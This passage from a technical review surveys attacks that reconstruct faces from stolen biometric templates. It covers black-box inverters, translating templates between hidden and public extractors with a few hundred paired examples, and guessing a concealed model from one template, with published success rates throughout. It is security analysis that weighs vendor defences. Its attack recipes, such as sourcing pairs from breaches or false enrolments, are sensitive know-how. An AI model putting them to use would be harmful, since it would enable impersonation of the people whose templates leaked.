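Edward and Joshua Vendrow (2021) use simulated annealing, which makes random changes and occasionally accepts a worse face to avoid getting stuck. Dong and colleagues (2023) use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates and repeatedly combines and alters the best ones. Neither method needs training pairs or a second face recognition model, because the hidden extractor is used to score every guess. Neither uses the extractor's architecture or weights, so concealing those doesn't hinder them.

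Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel ran both searches and NbNet against the same extractors as their own black-box attack, again at a false match rate of 0.1%.

| Black-box attack | ArcFace, MOBIO | ArcFace, LFW | ElasticFace, MOBIO | ElasticFace, LFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NbNet-B with perceptual loss | 15.24% | 40.25% | 43.81% | 58.16% |
| Simulated annealing | 28.10% | 58.88% | 43.33% | 52.88% |
| Genetic algorithm | 58.57% | 75.31% | 72.38% | 74.08% |
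| Trained mapping to StyleGAN3 | 81.90% | 77.16% | 89.05% | 83.43% |

The genetic algorithm came within two points of the trained inverter on ArcFace and LFW but was well behind on MOBIO. In the later paper, it outperformed the black-box inverter trained on generated faces when attacking ArcFace, by 74.48% to 71.31% on LFW and by 43.22% to 42.35% on AgeDB, possibly because the genetic algorithm gets feedback from the real target while the inverter learned from a substitute.

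NbNet's results show why comparing success rates between papers is unreliable. The same design passed about 94% of same-image tests against FaceNet, but its success rate against ArcFace was 40.25% on the same collection of photographs under a different protocol.

Searching takes so much computation that the Vendrows tested their method on only 20 images. Dai, Shen and colleagues (2025) write in *CLIP-FTI* that such searches need hundreds of passes through the networks for each image, while a trained inverter needs one.

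The two approaches also need access at different times. An attacker can train an inverter before stealing any templates and then invert a whole database offline, whereas a search has to query the extractor again for every stolen template. A vendor who notices a breach and cuts off access can therefore stop a search, but not an inverter that the attacker has already trained. If the attacker has a working copy of the software, the vendor can't cut off access.

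### CLIP-FTI, LBFTI and GMoE-FTI

Three inverters published between December 2025 and October 2026 improve on the StyleGAN3 attack in different ways. All three papers report results on LFW at a false match rate of 0.1%. The third column of the table lists the extractor that guided training, because that extractor determines whether an attack is really black-box.

| Inverter | Templates from | Extractor in the loss | Same-image test | Same-person test |
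|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-FTI | ArcFace | ElasticFace | 99.37% | 81.74% |
| CLIP-FTI | ElasticFace | ArcFace | 94.35% | 59.56% |
| LBFTI | ArcFace | ArcFace | 99.92% | 95.09% |
| LBFTI | ElasticFace | ElasticFace | 98.71% | 74.34% |
| GMoE-FTI | ArcFace | Five, including ArcFace | 99.15% | 57.20% |
| GMoE-FTI | ElasticFace | The same five, without ElasticFace | 36.37% | 16.49% |

CLIP-FTI tries to recover details such as the shape of the eyes, which earlier reconstructions tended to smooth over. It uses CLIP, a public model that matches images with written descriptions. The team wrote lists of descriptions for the eyes, nose, mouth and other parts of the face, and used CLIP to pick the best match from each list for every training photograph. They trained a small network to predict the features of those descriptions from the template. During an attack, a mapping network combines the template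 with this prediction to produce a StyleGAN3 code. The prediction makes information already in the template easier to use, but it adds no new information about the victim because it comes from the template.

In Dai and colleagues' paper, the attacker can query the hidden model through a development kit or online interface, and uses a substitute model in the loss. With ArcFace templates, their attack, CLIP-FTI, reached a same-person rate of 81.74%, compared with 46.55% for the earlier StyleGAN3 attack. With ElasticFace templates, the rate rose only from 58.61% to 59.56%. The size of the ArcFace gain is uncertain because two of the paper's ablation tables give different same-person rates, 81.74% and 72.29%, for what seems to be the same complete model on LFW.

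Other models also accepted CLIP-FTI's reconstructions from ArcFace templates more often than the earlier attack's. In the same-image test on LFW, HRNet accepted 65.23% of CLIP-FTI's reconstructions and 51.63% of the earlier attack's. The lightweight model GhostNet accepted 27.58% and 18.72%, respectively.

*LBFTI*, which some of the same researchers published in April 2026, does not use a pretrained generator. Four small networks produce the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth, and a fifth produces the skin. A sixth combines these parts, adds the background and takes in the template a second time. Without that second input, the same-person rate against ArcFace fell from 95.09% to 14.41%.

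The paper describes its attacker as black-box, with no access to gradients. However, training minimises the distance between the original template and the reconstruction's template, which normally requires the extractor's gradient. The results also list a single model as the source of both the templates and the loss. Unless the team used a substitute model without mentioning it, the 95.09% is a white-box result and doesn't show how well the attack works against a concealed extractor.

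An experiment with unrestricted queries still provides evidence about what a template contains. Reconstructions from ArcFace templates were tested on six models that had played no part in training. The same-person rate on LFW ranged from 59.54% for FaceNet to 94.08% for ElasticFace. On AgeDB, ArcFace itself accepted 99.07% of reconstructions in the same-image test but only 32.99% in the same-person test, presumably because a reconstruction shows the person at their age in the enrolled photograph.

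In a survey with 156 valid responses, people also matched reconstructions to the original faces, picking the correct face out of four in 91.79% of cases. The other three faces were chosen at random from LFW, so many may have been easy to rule out.

*LBFTI* also retested the earlier StyleGAN3 attack with the attacked extractor in the loss. Comparing its results with the black-box results from Dai and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much concealment helps in the harder same-person test. The rate was 46.55% black-box and 69.80% white-box with ArcFace templates, and 58.61% black-box and 41.13% white-box with ElasticFace templates. As before, the attacker with ArcFace in the loss did better each time. The size of the gap is much less certain, since the figures come from separate training runs in separate papers. For CLIP-FTI, the same two papers report 81.74% black-box and 62.76% white-box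 on ArcFace templates, the opposite order from the StyleGAN3 attack.

*GMoE-FTI*, from October 2026, considers an attacker who doesn't know which extractor produced the stolen templates. An inverter trained on one extractor's templates can fail on another's. Reconstructions from DSCasConv, an earlier inverter trained on ArcFace templates, passed 98.36% of same-person tests when the templates came from ArcFace, but 0.05% when they came from ElasticFace. The tests allowed a false match rate of 0.1%, so a stranger's photograph would do about as well. Reconstructions can still fool other systems, because any extractor can process a picture of a face, whereas a template is only meaningful with the extractor that made it.

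GMoE-FTI trains five mapping networks, one each for the extractors FaceNet, SphereFace, ArcFace, MagFace and SphereFace+. The team chose these extractors to represent five ways training can arrange templates in space. A classifier estimates which extractor's templates a stolen template most resembles, and the inverter weights the networks' outputs accordingly. The paper assumes query access to the five extractors. As with LBFTI, the training loss also requires their gradients, but all five are published models. The attacker needs no access to the extractor that produced the stolen template.

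The team then tested GMoE-FTI on templates from seven extractors that it had never queried. It passed between 24.74% and 36.55% of same-image tests and between 14.63% and 16.75% of same-person tests. The same-person rate was between 41.47% and 57.20% on the five extractors it had trained with. Concealment that also denies queries therefore prevented most, but not all, of this attacker's successes.

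It is hard to see why the attack works on the seven unseen extractors. If a vendor shuffled the numbers in all its templates in the same way, matching would be unaffected, but an inverter that had learned the old order would fail. Two separately trained extractors need not put their numbers in the same order either. On its own, each of the five mapping networks passed at most about 1% of the tests on the seven. Unless the evaluation has a flaw, the seven must have something more specific in common with the original five extractors, such as related starting weights. The paper does not identify this common feature, and a vendor's private extractor might not share it.

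### Public models in place of hidden ones

All of these experiments use a public extractor as the supposedly secret target, and it often closely resembles the attacker's substitute. ArcFace and ElasticFace were both trained on the MS-Celeb-1M photographs. *GMoE-FTI* puts them in the same one of its five categories, and *LBFTI* uses versions built on the same network design. Extractors this similar probably rate the same faces as alike, which is what a black-box attacker needs from a substitute. Public models may be worse substitutes for an extractor that a vendor builds on a different design and trains on its own private photographs.

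One experiment suggests that the resemblance is not essential. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel used ArcFace in the loss to invert templates from VGGFace, an older extractor that produces 2,048 numbers instead of 512 and crops faces differently. On LFW, an ElasticFace system accepted the reconstructions in 82.39% of attempts, and a system based on a fifth extractor, Swin, accepted them in 72.89%. However, the paper doesn't report how often VGGFace itself accepted them, which a vendor would need to know to judge the risk to its own system.

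The simulations also allow more access than a real attacker may have. The researchers can submit any image, as often as they like, and read the full template at full precision. A vendor might limit the number of queries or return only a decision. Many systems, including Microsoft's cloud service, never show templates to customers.

A simulated attacker also always queries the same version of the extractor that produced the stolen templates. Vendors update their software, and a retrained extractor can produce templates that are incompatible with the old ones. Someone who stole a database two years ago and buys the current development kit might train an inverter that works very well on the new version's templates but does no better on the stolen ones than DSCasConv did on ElasticFace's. They would need a copy of the old version, and experiments on public models can't measure how hard it would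 be to find one.

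## Comparisons between models: translating hidden templates with a few pairs

An inverter trained on one extractor's templates usually fails on another's, as DSCasConv did with templates from ElasticFace. How much this protects a vendor with a private extractor depends on why its templates differ from a public model's. The attacker needs a new inverter if the two extractors capture different information about a face. But they may capture much the same information and arrange the numbers differently, in which case the attacker only has to translate the stolen template into the public model's format, for which inverters already exist.

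### Why two models give different numbers

Suppose two models each produce templates of two numbers. Model A gives Anna the template (3, 4) and Ben (4, 3), while model B gives Anna (−4, 3) and Ben (−3, 4). Within either model, Anna's and Ben's templates have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. But Anna's templates from A and B have a similarity of (3 × (−4) + 4 × 3)/25 = 0, so a system that compared them would reject her.

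Model B's templates are model A's rotated by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). An attacker who has Anna's templates from both models, and assumes that the models differ by a rotation, can work out the angle. The attacker can then convert Ben's template from A into his template from B without running either model.

Real extractors have a good reason to differ in this way. During training, a final layer W typically turns the template h into a score for each person in the training photographs. *Measured or Real?* (2026), a paper on measurements taken from neural networks, points out that a rotation Q of the templates changes nothing if the final layer rotates with them:

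(WQᵀ)(Qh) = Wh

A rotation preserves the angle between any two templates, so it doesn't affect how well the finished system works. Training uses only the scores, so it doesn't favor one rotation over another, and the random starting weights can determine which one a model ends up with.

The same paper measured the effect on networks that classify small pictures of objects and differ only in their random seeds. The correlation between the same position in two networks' outputs averaged 0.005. After a rotation fitted on half of the test images, it averaged 0.902 on the other half.

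None of this proves that extractors with different designs and training photographs also differ by little more than a rotation. A partial argument covers classifiers that learn the same categories. If two of them give identical scores, then W₁h₁ = W₂h₂, and solving for h₂ gives a linear map that depends only on the two final layers. Face extractors often learn from different people, so their final layers don't share a set of categories, and the question has to be settled by experiment.

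### Ten extractors and ninety maps

In *Canonical Face Embeddings*, McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2021) downloaded ten face extractors that differed in one or more of training photographs, network design and training loss. The networks ranged from about 6 million to 44.5 million weights, and the training collections from 500,000 to 17 million photographs.

To map extractor A onto extractor B, the team ran 11,856 photographs from IJB-C through both, which gave 11,856 pairs of templates. They then looked for the matrix M that brings A's templates closest to B's, by making the total of

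|M a − b|

over all the pairs as small as possible, where a and b are the two templates of one photograph. They fitted two kinds of map. The linear map can stretch and shear the templates as well as turn them, while the second kind can only rotate them. For the rotation, they combined the two sets of templates into one matrix, split that into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation, and threw away the stretch.

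An attacker who has image-template pairs from the hidden extractor can get the same material by running each image through a public extractor and pairing the two templates.

The team tested each map on a separate set of 457,519 IJB-C images. They compared mapped templates from A with unmapped templates from B and measured the true accept rate, the share of genuine comparisons that the system accepts. At a false match rate of 1%, the ten extractors had a mean true accept rate of 0.96 when both templates came from the same extractor. Across the 90 combinations of source and target, the mean was 0.95 with a linear map and 0.91 with a rotation.

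Those averages slightly overstate how well the method works. The IJB-C test combines several photographs or video frames of a person when available, which reduces errors, and a false match rate of 1% is lenient. At 0.1%, the most accurate extractors still mapped well onto each other, but the weaker ones were less effective substitutes for the stronger ones. At even stricter thresholds, some combinations failed.

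A linear map can rearrange information that a network has extracted, but it can't supply much that is missing, even though a 512 by 512 matrix has 262,144 adjustable numbers. *Exploring the Interchangeability of CNN Embedding Spaces* (2020), an earlier paper by the same researchers, mapped between ten networks that classify objects and between four face extractors. As a control, it also mapped the output of one of the object classifiers, with random, untrained weights, onto the trained networks. The best accuracy was 5.47%, compared with roughly 63% to 83% when the source was a trained network.

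For an attacker, the number of pairs needed matters more than the last few points of accuracy. McNeely-White and colleagues repeated the rotation test with random subsets of 1,024 and 256 photographs, averaging over three subsets of each size. Many combinations of extractors performed almost as well as they had with all 11,856 photographs. Others performed much worse, generally those whose two extractors differed most in accuracy.

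It is surprising that 256 pairs are ever enough, because most of these templates have 512 numbers, and 256 pairs can determine the rotation in at most 256 of the 512 directions. The rotation is arbitrary in the rest, but the templates of real faces probably vary little in those directions. The team cites research by Gong and others, which found that the templates of common face extractors vary in far fewer dimensions than they have numbers.

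The worst maps involved an extractor trained on Glint360K, the largest of the collections, with a shortcut that calculates each score using a random 10% of the people. It mapped badly onto three of the weaker extractors, two built on the Inception-ResNet design and one on MobileNet. A nearly identical extractor, trained on the same photographs without the shortcut, mapped consistently well. So the shortcut affected how well the templates translated, even though it barely affected accuracy. A vendor could perhaps exploit this, but one example is too little to rely on, and the extractor trained with the shortcut mapped well in many other combinations.

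All ten extractors were public, but the team had also used the method on two models that they could not run. In a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, two participants supplied face templates from images and video frames, but not the images or frames. This was meant to simulate sources who must stay anonymous, such as whistleblowers. Each template had a random identifier, and templates from the two participants with the same identifier came from the same face in the same image. The team used these pairs to fit a linear map, which let them link faces across the two models without seeing the faces or knowing anything about the models.

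This is probably the closest the mapping research comes to a truly concealed extractor. The evidence is thin, because the paper gives no accuracy figures for it and the two participants may well have used public networks. The team linked the templates but did not invert them. They suggested that an attacker could translate a stolen template into the format of an accessible model, reconstruct the face from it and impersonate the victim, but they left testing that to others.

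Linking templates across models is harmful even if the attacker never reconstructs a face. An attacker who has a database of named people enrolled under model B can translate an unnamed template from model A, search the database with it, and use the best match to identify the person.

### A retrained model as a revocable key

If two copies of a model give templates that do not match, an operator could treat the copy as a key and change it after a theft. Bhatta, King and Bowyer (2025) propose this in *Deep CNN Face Matchers Inherently Support Revocable Biometric Templates*. The operator trains many copies of one extractor and records which copy each person is enrolled under. When someone's template leaks, the operator assigns that person to a fresh copy and makes a new template from an archived or newly taken photograph, leaving everyone else's enrolment unchanged.

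The scheme needs copies of a model that are equally accurate but incompatible with each other. To test this, the team trained ten copies each of three network designs, using the same photographs and settings. Two of the designs were versions of ResNet, a common choice for face extractors, and the copies of each were almost equally accurate. The larger ResNet averaged 97.49% on five standard benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 0.04 points between copies. Accuracy varied more between copies of the third design, a vision transformer. Each copy took 10 to 18 hours to train on four graphics cards, so an operator could train many of them.

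The ten copies of each design can be paired in 45 ways. For each pair, the team took two photographs of the same person, ran one through each copy and compared the templates. Even the highest score fell below the threshold for a false match rate of 1 in 10,000. One person's templates from two copies typically scored lower than two different people's templates from the same copy. Anna's templates from the two models likewise score 0 against each other, while hers and Ben's score 0.96 within either model.

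This need not contradict McNeely-White and colleagues, because the two teams measured different things. Bhatta and colleagues compared raw templates by cosine similarity and did not try to map one copy's templates onto another's. Templates from the ten extractors in the 2021 paper don't match without a map either. *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning* (2020) had already reported a mismatch between raw templates. It trained an old face model on half the people in a collection and a new one on all of them, and found, "unsurprisingly", that their templates were incompatible.

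Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) addressed the dispute in *Are Face Embeddings Compatible Across Deep Neural Network Models?*, using four face extractors (ArcFace, AdaFace, MagFace and KPRPE) that differ in design, training photographs or loss. They fitted each map between extractors on 70% of the people in a collection and tested it on the other 30%, to see whether it worked for new people. At a false match rate of 1%, systems accepted about 1% of genuine comparisons without a map, which is no better than guessing. With a map, they accepted 96.66% on LFW, 89.06% on WebFace and 64.20% on CFP, a collection of celebrity photographs.

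Maps fitted on CFP's frontal portraits also worked on LFW's news photographs, with a true accept rate of 88.21%. With a tenth of the fitting data, the rotation still identified the right person more than 70% of the time. Maps between general-purpose image models such as CLIP were much less accurate, with true accept rates between 22% and 32%, so the agreement seems strongest among models trained to tell people apart.

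Rubab and colleagues conclude that revocability is more fragile than people had assumed. They show this for different extractors, not for retrained copies of one, and neither team fitted a map between Bhatta and colleagues' own copies. Such a map would probably work, because the copies share their training photographs, design and settings, and so should have more in common than ArcFace and KPRPE do. The retrained object classifiers in *Measured or Real?* also lined up well after a rotation.

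Retraining stops a thief who submits the old template directly to the matching software. It also stops one who wants to translate the old template into the new copy's format but has no pairs that connect the two copies. It does little against inversion, because a thief who turns the revoked template into a picture can submit that picture to the new copy, which will process it like any other photograph of the same face. Bhatta and colleagues discount this possibility on the grounds that reconstructing a face requires "precise knowledge of the model's training process, architecture details" and more, but the black-box attacks described earlier needed no such knowledge of the extractor they inverted.

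Some vendors may not even get the protection against replay. The 2020 paper on backward compatibility proposes training a new model so that its templates can be compared with the old ones, which spares the vendor from recomputing every template after an update. Customers' existing databases then stay usable, but so does any template stolen before the update.

### Enrolling faces before the theft

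McNeely-White and colleagues' untested suggestion was to translate the template first and then invert it. *Model-Free Template Reconstruction Attack with Feature Converter*, from 2022, tried a version of this for an attacker who can never query the extractor freely. The attack has four stages:

1. The attacker enrols a number of known faces in the target system, as a legitimate user would.
2. The system's database leaks. The attacker finds the templates of the known faces by their identifiers, and so has image-template pairs.
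3. The attacker trains a small network, the feature converter, to turn each of these templates into the one that a public extractor gives for the same image.
4. For each victim, the attacker converts the stolen template and searches for a face that the public extractor turns into something similar. A face generator keeps the candidates realistic.

An attacker normally can't use a public substitute's gradient to guide such a search, because the numbers in the substitute's templates don't correspond to those in the stolen template. After conversion they correspond at least roughly, so the attacker has a usable gradient even if the original model's weights are hidden.

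The team used a public extractor as the target and treated it as hidden. The attacker's own extractor had a different design and was trained on a different collection of photographs. The team gave the attacker 20 photographs of each enrolled person, all from CASIA-WebFace, and attacked 300 templates from each of three collections. The table shows how often the target accepted the reconstruction in the same-image test.

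| People enrolled | Pairs | CASIA-WebFace | LFW | IJB-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 20% | 17% | 6% |
| 40 | 800 | 34% | 27% | 22% |
| 80 | 1,600 | 55% | 49% | 35% |
| 320 | 6,400 | 75% | 73% | 54% |
| 1,280 | 25,600 | 88% | 90% | 70% |
| 5,120 | 102,400 | 90% | 91% | 76% |
| NbNet, for comparison | 19.2 million | 94% | 88% | 78% |

The team set the acceptance threshold where the target was most accurate rather than at a stated false match rate, so these percentages can't be compared with those from other papers. Within the table, the converter nearly matches NbNet using a tiny fraction of the pairs.

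The paper describes the attacker's enrolments as a small number, which they are compared with 19.2 million, but 1,280 people with 20 photographs each is a lot to enrol in a real system unnoticed. Someone who can open accounts remotely might manage it over time, though the operator of an office door would surely notice. Ten false accounts are more plausible, and with ten people the attack succeeded on 17% of LFW templates. That may be enough for an attacker who only needs to get in as somebody, but the odds are poor for one who is after a particular person.

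### An adapter for a face foundation model

The attack in *Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model* (2024) needs far fewer pairs. It uses Arc2Face, a public model whose developers fine-tuned existing image networks on 42 million face photographs. Arc2Face turns templates into realistic faces, but only templates from the one extractor its developers used. Retraining it for each hidden extractor would be impractical, so the attacker trains an adapter that translates the hidden extractor's templates into the format Arc2Face accepts.

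The adapter is a single linear layer, in effect the same 512 by 512 matrix that McNeely-White and colleagues fitted. The attacker runs some photographs through both extractors and adjusts the matrix until the translated templates are as close as possible to the other extractor's templates of the same photographs. Fitting the matrix with 600 photographs took 0.38 seconds on one graphics card, not counting the time to compute the templates. The attacker only has to do this once to invert any number of stolen templates.

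The team attacked six public extractors as if they were hidden. The table gives success rates on LFW, at a false match rate of 0.1%, for attempts to enter the system that leaked the template. The second-to-last row gives the best result the team got from a dozen earlier attack configurations, and the last row shows how often each extractor accepts genuine photographs.

| Training photographs | ArcFace | ElasticFace | AttentionNet | HRNet | RepVGG | Swin |
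|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 89.30% | 80.20% | 57.40% | 48.04% | 43.70% | 73.79% |
| 600 | 90.78% | 82.88% | 64.01% | 56.88% | 50.07% | 78.59% |
| 1,000 | 93.60% | 88.27% | 73.12% | 69.59% | 57.80% | 84.25% |
| 2,000 | 94.82% | 91.41% | 77.02% | 77.52% | 63.03% | 87.25% |
| 10,000 | 95.69% | 92.95% | 78.53% | 80.55% | 66.71% | 87.97% |
| Best earlier attack | 90.67% | 92.27% | 62.20% | 68.99% | 44.56% | 82.21% |
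| Genuine photographs | 96.40% | 94.70% | 72.77% | 78.43% | 58.07% | 87.83% |

Most of the benefit came from the first 2,000 photographs. Increasing the number to 10,000 added less than four percentage points for every extractor, and increasing it to 15,000 made almost no difference. The smallest set had 500 photographs, slightly fewer than the number of values in a template, so it can't fully determine the matrix, but it was still enough to break into the ArcFace system nine times in ten.

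The paper states that 600 photographs are enough to outperform earlier methods, and the trade publication Biometric Update repeated this in *Alarming gains in face reconstruction from biometric templates made by researchers* (2025). The claim holds for three of the six extractors. Swin needed 800 photographs, HRNet 1,000 and ElasticFace 10,000. This makes little difference to a vendor, since a few thousand photographs are still very few.

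The extractors that reject many genuine users also reject more of the reconstructions, which accounts for much of the spread between columns. RepVGG accepts only 58.07% of genuine photographs at this threshold. It accepted more of the reconstructions, 66.71%, because each reconstruction is made to match the template it will be compared with, while a genuine user is compared using a different photograph. ArcFace's high figures may also be partly due to its similarity to the extractor behind Arc2Face, which has the same training loss and the same kind of 100-layer network but different training photographs and starting weights. A hidden extractor with less in common might need more pairs, or its templates might never translate as well.

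The attack was also effective on other collections. With the full training set of 60,000 photographs, the success rate was between 98.57% and 100% on MOBIO's phone pictures. On AgeDB, the success rate was 86.42% for ArcFace, compared with at most 58.80% in earlier attacks on that model, and at least 78.43% for the other five models.

Systems built on the other five extractors also accepted many of the faces reconstructed from LFW's ArcFace templates. ElasticFace accepted 92.40% of them, Swin 86.70%, HRNet 76.24%, AttentionNet 73.40% and RepVGG 52.54%. Each figure is within six percentage points of the rate at which that extractor accepts genuine photographs. This weakens the case for revoking templates by retraining the model. If a system with a different design accepts a picture made from an ArcFace template, a retrained copy of ArcFace should accept it too.

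The adapter attack often gets the person's age wrong, has difficulty with extreme expressions and poses, and sometimes changes the person's apparent ethnicity. Some reconstructions also have visible artefacts, probably because the adapter produced a template unlike those Arc2Face was trained on. A human guard might detect these faults more readily than the software does.

The paper assumes query access, but the experiment uses it only to obtain templates for the training photographs, and templates obtained any other way would work as well. If the attacker does have access to an interface, six hundred queries could pass for a customer's trial run, unlike the millions NbNet needed.

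### How many pairs are enough

Of the two translation attacks, the feature converter succeeded in 27% of attempts on LFW with 800 pairs, while the adapter succeeded in 44% to 89% with only 500. The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but two differences stand out. The converter has four layers with non-linear steps between them, so it has more weights to set from a similar number of pairs. Its pairs also came from only 40 people, whereas the adapter's photographs came from FFHQ, a varied collection gathered from the internet, and were presumably mostly of different people. Mai and colleagues found that extra photographs of the same person add little when training an inverter. This is likely true of translation too, in which case an attacker would do better with one photograph each of 600 people than with 20 each of 30.

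Translation may not be necessary when pairs are scarce. Ahmad, Fuller and Mahmood (2022), in *Privacy Attacks Against Biometric Models with Fewer Samples*, trained an inverter directly on 1,500 image-template pairs from 39 people. At a false match rate of 1%, the target accepted 85% of the reconstructions in the same-image test. For 82% of the reconstructions, the closest match among the other photographs showed the right person.

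They then gave the attacker templates of the same 1,500 photographs from five versions of the target, saved at different stages of its training. The inverter was also trained to identify which version produced each template. This raised the two figures to 91% and 86%. Developers keep intermediate versions for debugging, so an intruder who reached the part of the network where they are stored might find them.

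The target in these tests was a small model trained on 1,982 LFW photographs of 50 people, and the attacker's photographs also came from LFW. A commercial extractor has to distinguish far more people, and its templates may take more examples to invert from scratch. The adapter avoids that problem by using a model already trained on 42 million faces for the hard part, generating the face.

For extractors like those in the adapter experiment, between 500 and 2,000 pairs from different people are enough. Nobody knows whether that holds for commercial models, whose owners have not published comparable tests. McNeely-White and colleagues fitted rotations with 256 pairs, which suggests that the minimum could be lower, but they tested the rotations only for matching.

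### Where an attacker could find the pairs

An attacker may be able to get a few hundred pairs without an interface. The simplest source is a breach that exposes photographs along with templates. Many systems keep the enrolment photographs to show to staff or so that the vendor can recompute the templates after an update. A thief who has a person's photograph doesn't need to invert that person's template. But if the system has deleted some of the photographs, the thief can use the records that still have both to learn a map that works on the records that have only a template.

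If the stolen records include names, the attacker can also look for public photographs of the same people, for example on an employer's staff page or on social media, and run those through a public extractor. The two templates in each pair would then come from different photographs. McNeely-White and colleagues say that the templates in a pair only have to come from the same person, but in their experiment they computed the maps from pairs that shared a photograph. Pairs from photographs that differ in lighting, expression and age would be noisier, and an attacker would probably need more of them.

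The DARPA case suggests that two sets of templates with shared identifiers could be a third source of pairs. Suppose that two companies' template databases leak, both list customers by email address, and only one company's extractor is public. Each customer in both databases provides a pair, even if neither database contains photographs. The attacker can then translate the hidden extractor's remaining templates into the public extractor's format and invert them there.

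An attacker who plans ahead can enrol faces before the theft, as in the feature converter attack. An insider could do so more easily, and a reseller or installer may have already enrolled hundreds of people as part of their normal work.

The pairs must come from the version of the extractor that made the stolen templates, and the vendor may have since replaced that version. But the mapping between two versions' templates may be close to a rotation, so an attacker who already has an inverter for the new version might need templates from both versions for only a few hundred people.

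All of these routes require photographs, names, shared identifiers or the attacker's own enrolments in addition to the templates. An attacker who has only the templates has no pairs for fitting the map, and would have to infer it from how the templates are spread out relative to one another.

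## Experiments in which the attacker cannot query the hidden model

If the hidden extractor is a public model, an attacker who has stolen only templates can identify it and generate examples with a downloaded copy. If it isn't, the attacker can try to translate the templates into a public model's format without paired examples. Researchers have tested the first approach on faces, but the second mostly on text.

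### Guessing the model from one template

Tangari and colleagues' attacker has a single template and knows that it came from a face. The attack relies on one assumption, that the vendor started from a pretrained network anyone can download. The vendor may use this network unchanged or train it further on other photographs (fine-tuning). The team argues that starting from a public network is common in biometrics because few organisations have enough images to train one from scratch. They accept that this argument is weaker for faces, since large public collections of face photographs exist.

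The attack has two phases. In the first, the attacker collects candidate networks, runs photographs through each, and labels every template with the network that produced it. The attacker then trains a classifier to predict the network from the template. The team trained a separate classifier for each template length, using 10,000 labelled templates.

The approach works because a network leaves traces of its design in its output. In a preliminary test on 5,000 small networks that recognise handwritten digits, a classifier used 300 numbers from inside a network to identify its type of activation function in 91.6% of cases (25% by chance) and its training algorithm in 92.7% (33% by chance). Templates may therefore reveal part of an architecture that a vendor conceals. Face extractors are far larger, and the team considers recovering all their details this way unrealistic. The attacker in the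 team's experiments only has to pick the right network from a list.

With four candidates for each template length, the classifiers identified unmodified face models in 78.66% to 99.78% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. Models were easier to identify from templates of 2,048 numbers than from templates of 128. The candidates came from only five networks because the team also counted outputs from intermediate layers as separate extractors, and outputs from different layers may be unusually easy to tell apart.

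A larger, more convincing test used 105 image models from TensorFlow Hub, a public library, with further training on face photographs. The classifier chose correctly in 97.62% of cases from the longest list, which had 39 candidates. Many of the 105 models shared a design, including 16 versions of ResNet, but the classifiers misidentified only 2.88% of the ResNet templates, so they were recognising particular sets of weights as well as general designs.

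A real thief would probably do better, because a stolen database contains many templates from one extractor. Even if the classifier were right only half the time, its most common guess across a few hundred templates would usually be correct, unless its wrong guesses were all the same model. The thief could also check this guess by inverting a stolen template and running the resulting face through the guessed model. If the guess is right, the new template should be close to the stolen one.

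### Inverting with the guessed model

In the second phase, the attacker trains an inverter on the guessed model. If the guess is correct and the vendor uses that model unchanged, concealment doesn't protect the templates, because the attacker has the exact extractor, including its weights, and can query it without limit to generate training pairs.

The inverter is trained to reduce both the difference in pixels and the differences in the outputs of several layers of the guessed model. Training used about 190,000 face photographs and took 10 to 12 hours on one graphics card. The team trained one inverter for each extractor, so the results below seem to assume a correct guess.

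Each cell in the table gives two success rates, first for the same-image test and then for the same-person test, both at a false match rate of 1%. The columns differ in what the attacker's training photographs have in common with the system's.

| Extractor | Same people, same preprocessing | Other people, same preprocessing | Different preprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SENet50 | 92.0% / 89.0% | 88.1% / 84.8% | 41.2% / 23.3% |
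| VGG16 | 87.9% / 75.7% | 83.2% / 72.6% | 39.3% / 31.9% |
| ResNet50 | 45.4% / 41.7% | 32.0% / 29.8% | 25.3% / 17.0% |
| OpenFace | 35.3% / 27.4% | 35.1% / 34.9% | 32.3% / 31.1% |
| FaceNet | 18.0% / 9.5% | 12.8% / 5.6% | 9.9% / 5.3% |

The best result, 92%, comes from an attacker whose training photographs include other pictures of the enrolled people. The second column is a better guide, and SENet50 does almost as badly there.

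The low figures for FaceNet probably reflect a weak inverter. NbNet passed about 95% of same-image tests against FaceNet, even at a false match rate of 0.1%, and the different photographs used in the two experiments are unlikely to explain so large a gap. An attacker who correctly guessed that the hidden model was FaceNet could today use NbNet or one of its successors.

### Preprocessing and repeated enrolment

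Preprocessing is done to a photograph before it reaches the extractor. Tangari and colleagues compared two common tools for cropping faces. MTCNN finds the face and cuts it out. Dlib also warps the image so that the eyes, nose and mouth always sit in the same places. When the attacker used MTCNN and the system used Dlib, the success rate against SENet50 fell by more than half. Guessing accuracy in the first phase also fell, by about 10 to 12 percentage points for unmodified models.

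A vendor that conceals its cropping method therefore gains some protection even if it uses a public network. This protection may not last, because popular cropping tools are limited in number and an attacker could train an inverter for each.

Many systems store several templates for each person, which helps the attacker. In the same-person test against ResNet50, with different preprocessing, the attack succeeded 17.0% of the time with one stolen template, 37.7% with five templates of the same person, and 43.9% with ten. An attack counted as successful if the system accepted any of the reconstructions. Part of the increase comes from having more attempts, since ten unrelated strangers would have roughly a 10% chance of at least one false match at this threshold. A system that locks after a few failures would limit this advantage.

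Using all the reconstructions also helped to identify the victim. In this test, the system picks a name from a fixed list, and a random choice would be right 0.3% of the time. With different preprocessing, one reconstruction led to the right name in 15.1% of cases, and taking the most frequent answer from ten reconstructions raised this to 35.3%.

### Fine-tuned extractors

Fine-tuning changes the extractor's weights, so an attacker who correctly guesses the underlying public model still has only an approximation of the extractor. The team fine-tuned ResNet50 on increasingly large sets of photographs and attacked each version with an inverter made for the original. The larger fine-tuning runs also retrained more of the network's five blocks of layers. The third column shows how often the classifier recognised the underlying public model from a template of 2,048 numbers.

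| Fine-tuning photographs | Blocks retrained | Correct guesses | Same-image test | Same-person test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.08% | 38.1% | 33.3% |
| 8,079 | 1 | 98.55% | 36.5% | 29.9% |
| 15,005 | 2 | 97.73% | 35.1% | 30.1% |
| 23,343 | 3 | 82.15% | 15.5% | 14.6% |
| 34,548 | 3 | 83.41% | 12.8% | 13.9% |
| 58,878 | 5 | 67.22% | 7.13% | 5.60% |

The success rates for the unmodified model are a little higher than those in the earlier table, which comes from a separate test of the same extractor.

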